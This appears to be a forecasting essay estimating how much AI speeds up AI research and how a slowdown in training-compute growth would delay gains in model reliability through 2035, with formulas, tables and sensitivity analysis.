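Even very productive researchers need compute to test their ideas. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double overall progress. Growth in training compute has not sped up, so algorithmic progress would have to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, algorithmic progress rises only as the square root of labour. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI, Cotra concludes that AI would have to make researchers four to nine times as fast.

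That is enough to start the acceleration but not to maintain it. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more. Cotra guesses that Anthropic's researchers now need to be about ten times as fast. In informal polls, staff put the figure as high as 12x, but METR gave those answers little weight.

The effect is much smaller under lower estimates of how much AI helps. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd discusses Anthropic's spring 2026 survey, in which staff said Claude Mythos Preview made them 4x as productive. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the true gain at about 1.6x. Todd calculated that a 1.6x gain in labour would speed up overall progress by only about 1.2x, because research also needs compute.

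Mythos had nevertheless made about six months' worth of progress in two months on Anthropic's index. Todd thought an unusually large training run was a more likely cause than faster research, noting that the model cost about five times as much to use. METR's later finding about training compute is evidence against larger training runs as the explanation for the whole year's progress, though one could still explain Mythos's.

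Experimental compute may explain more. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. The essay uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Making labour ten times as productive makes software progress 3.5 times as fast if R&D compute stays the same, and ten times as fast if R&D compute also rises tenfold. Anthropic has not published its R&D compute figures, but Tadepalli infers from the company's incentives that this compute has grown, and so attributes less than 50% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, compared with METR's 80%. METR found that larger training runs do not explain the speed-up, but experiments use separate compute, which could still have grown.

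If Tadepalli is right, the recent speed-up is itself partly a product of compute growth and would fade in a slowdown.

In Whitfill's variant with researchers, if compute grows 1.4x a year, research labour has to grow about 6x a year for algorithms to keep improving 3.5x a year. Over the six years from 2030 through 2035, that would be a 50,000-fold increase, which no company could achieve by hiring. AI systems that do research need chips, and compute would grow only 7.5-fold over that period, so nearly all of the increase would have to come from getting more research out of each chip.

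Growth of this kind is believable for a year or two. Anthropic's staff estimated the help from AI at 2x in February 2026 and at up to 12x in October, which is faster than 6x a year if those estimates are reliable. Assuming that such growth lasts six years is close to assuming the software-only singularity that Whitfill and colleagues left out. Without that assumption, algorithmic progress in this variant slows a little less than compute growth does.

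Companies may also respond to scarce compute by investing more in algorithms. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* expects this to offset part of the slowdown, and Lu argues that rising costs push developers to look for efficiency in hardware, algorithms and systems. This is another reason to expect progress to slow proportionally less than compute growth, but neither paper estimates how much the extra effort would achieve.

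A slowdown that companies chose could restrain algorithmic progress as well as compute. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Better algorithms lower pretraining loss just as more compute does, but Kaplan notes that the loss does not depend on RL. Developers could therefore still add nines through RL unless the other measurements also limited it.

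### The pace at each growth rate

The two extreme cases differ in how a compute slowdown affects algorithmic progress. In the proportional case, algorithmic progress slows by the same percentage as compute growth, with both measured in logarithms. In the independent case, algorithms keep improving 3.5x a year regardless of compute growth.

The calculation uses the error exponent of 0.27 that follows from the horizon elasticity and the Weibull curve (0.2724 before rounding). With compute growing 5x a year and algorithms improving 3.5x, the pace is

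0.2724 × (log10(5) + log10(3.5)) = 0.34 nines a year

or one nine every three years. If compute growth falls to 2.5x, its logarithm drops to 57% of the old value. In the proportional case the whole pace drops to 57%, which is 0.19. In the independent case, only the first term in the brackets shrinks, and the pace is 0.26.

| Growth in training compute | Pace if algorithms slow in proportion | Algorithmic gain in that case | Pace if algorithms keep improving 3.5x |
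|---|---|---|---|
| 5x a year | 0.34 | 3.5x a year | 0.34 |
| 2.5x a year | 0.19 | 2.0x a year | 0.26 |
| 1.4x a year | 0.07 | 1.3x a year | 0.19 |

When compute grows 2.5x a year, the two assumptions give fairly similar rates of progress. At 1.4x, a nine takes 14 years in the proportional case and a little over five in the independent case. In the variant with researchers, it takes about ten years (0.10 nines a year) if hiring continues.

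### One path to 2035

Suppose training compute grows 5x a year from 2027 to 2029 and 1.4x a year from 2030 to 2035. The first three years add 1.02 nines. The next six add 0.42 if algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, and 1.13 if it does not. The total over all nine years is therefore 1.4 or 2.1 nines, compared with 3.0 if compute keeps growing 5x a year.

For a model that succeeds on 90% of a fixed set of tasks at the start of 2027, the dates are as follows.

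| Success rate | No slowdown | Algorithms independent | Algorithms proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | End of 2029 | End of 2029 | End of 2029 |
| 99.9% | Late 2032 | Early 2035 | Late 2043 |
| 99.99% | Late 2035 | Mid-2040 | 2058 |

The slowdown does not delay 99% reliability, because the model reaches it just before compute growth falls. It delays 99.9% by two years in the independent case and 11 in the proportional one, and 99.99% by about five and 22 years, respectively. The delays grow quickly with each further nine, though the later dates assume that 1.4x growth continues for decades, which nobody can forecast.

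The proportional dates are also a little too late, because algorithmic progress would take time to slow down. With λ at 1, this delay adds about 0.13 nines by the end of 2035 and raises the total from 1.4 to nearly 1.6.

### Which input matters most

If the hazard rate is constant, the error exponent is 0.45 instead of 0.27, which raises every figure by two thirds. The pace is then 0.56 nines a year at 5x compute growth. At 1.4x growth, it is 0.12 nines a year in the proportional case and 0.31 in the independent case.

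| Nines gained from 2027 to 2035 | α = 0.27 | α = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Slowdown, algorithms independent | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Slowdown, algorithms proportional | 1.4 | 2.4 |

A model with the higher exponent gains more nines even in the proportional case than a model with the lower exponent does in the independent case. The next table starts from the proportional case at α = 0.27 and changes one input at a time.

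| Change | Nines gained from 2027 to 2035 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4 |
| Exponent of 0.45 | 2.4 |
| Exponent of 0.185, the median from Apple's benchmarks | 1.0 |
| Compute grows 2.5x a year after 2029 instead of 1.4x | 2.2 |
| Algorithms do not slow | 2.1 |
| Algorithms improve 6x a year before the slowdown instead of 3.5x | 1.7 |
| The slowdown starts a year later | 1.7 |

The total depends most on the exponent. Varying the exponent from 0.185 to 0.45 changes the total by 1.4 nines, about twice the effect of either the depth of the slowdown or the behaviour of algorithms. A one-year error in the starting date matters much less.

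The exponent does not affect the share of progress that a slowdown removes, however, because it multiplies every case equally. On this path, developers keep 47% of the gain they would otherwise have made if algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute, and 70% if it does not. The exponent is therefore the first concern in forecasting how reliable models will be in 2035, but the share of progress lost to a compute slowdown depends on how fast algorithms improve without more chips.

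How much a slowdown reduces the pace also depends on how fast compute is growing now. If Kaplan is right that algorithms have recently contributed more than outsiders thought, compute growth has less far to fall. Suppose effective compute still grows 17.5x a year, but training compute grows only 3x and algorithms improve 5.8x. If training compute growth then fell to 1.4x a year, the pace would be 0.10 nines a year in the proportional case and 0.25 in the independent one, instead of 0.07 and 0.19.

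Although algorithms have contributed a lot in the past, a compute slowdown could slow their progress too. Anthropic's algorithms may have improved so quickly because its researchers had more chips for experiments each year.
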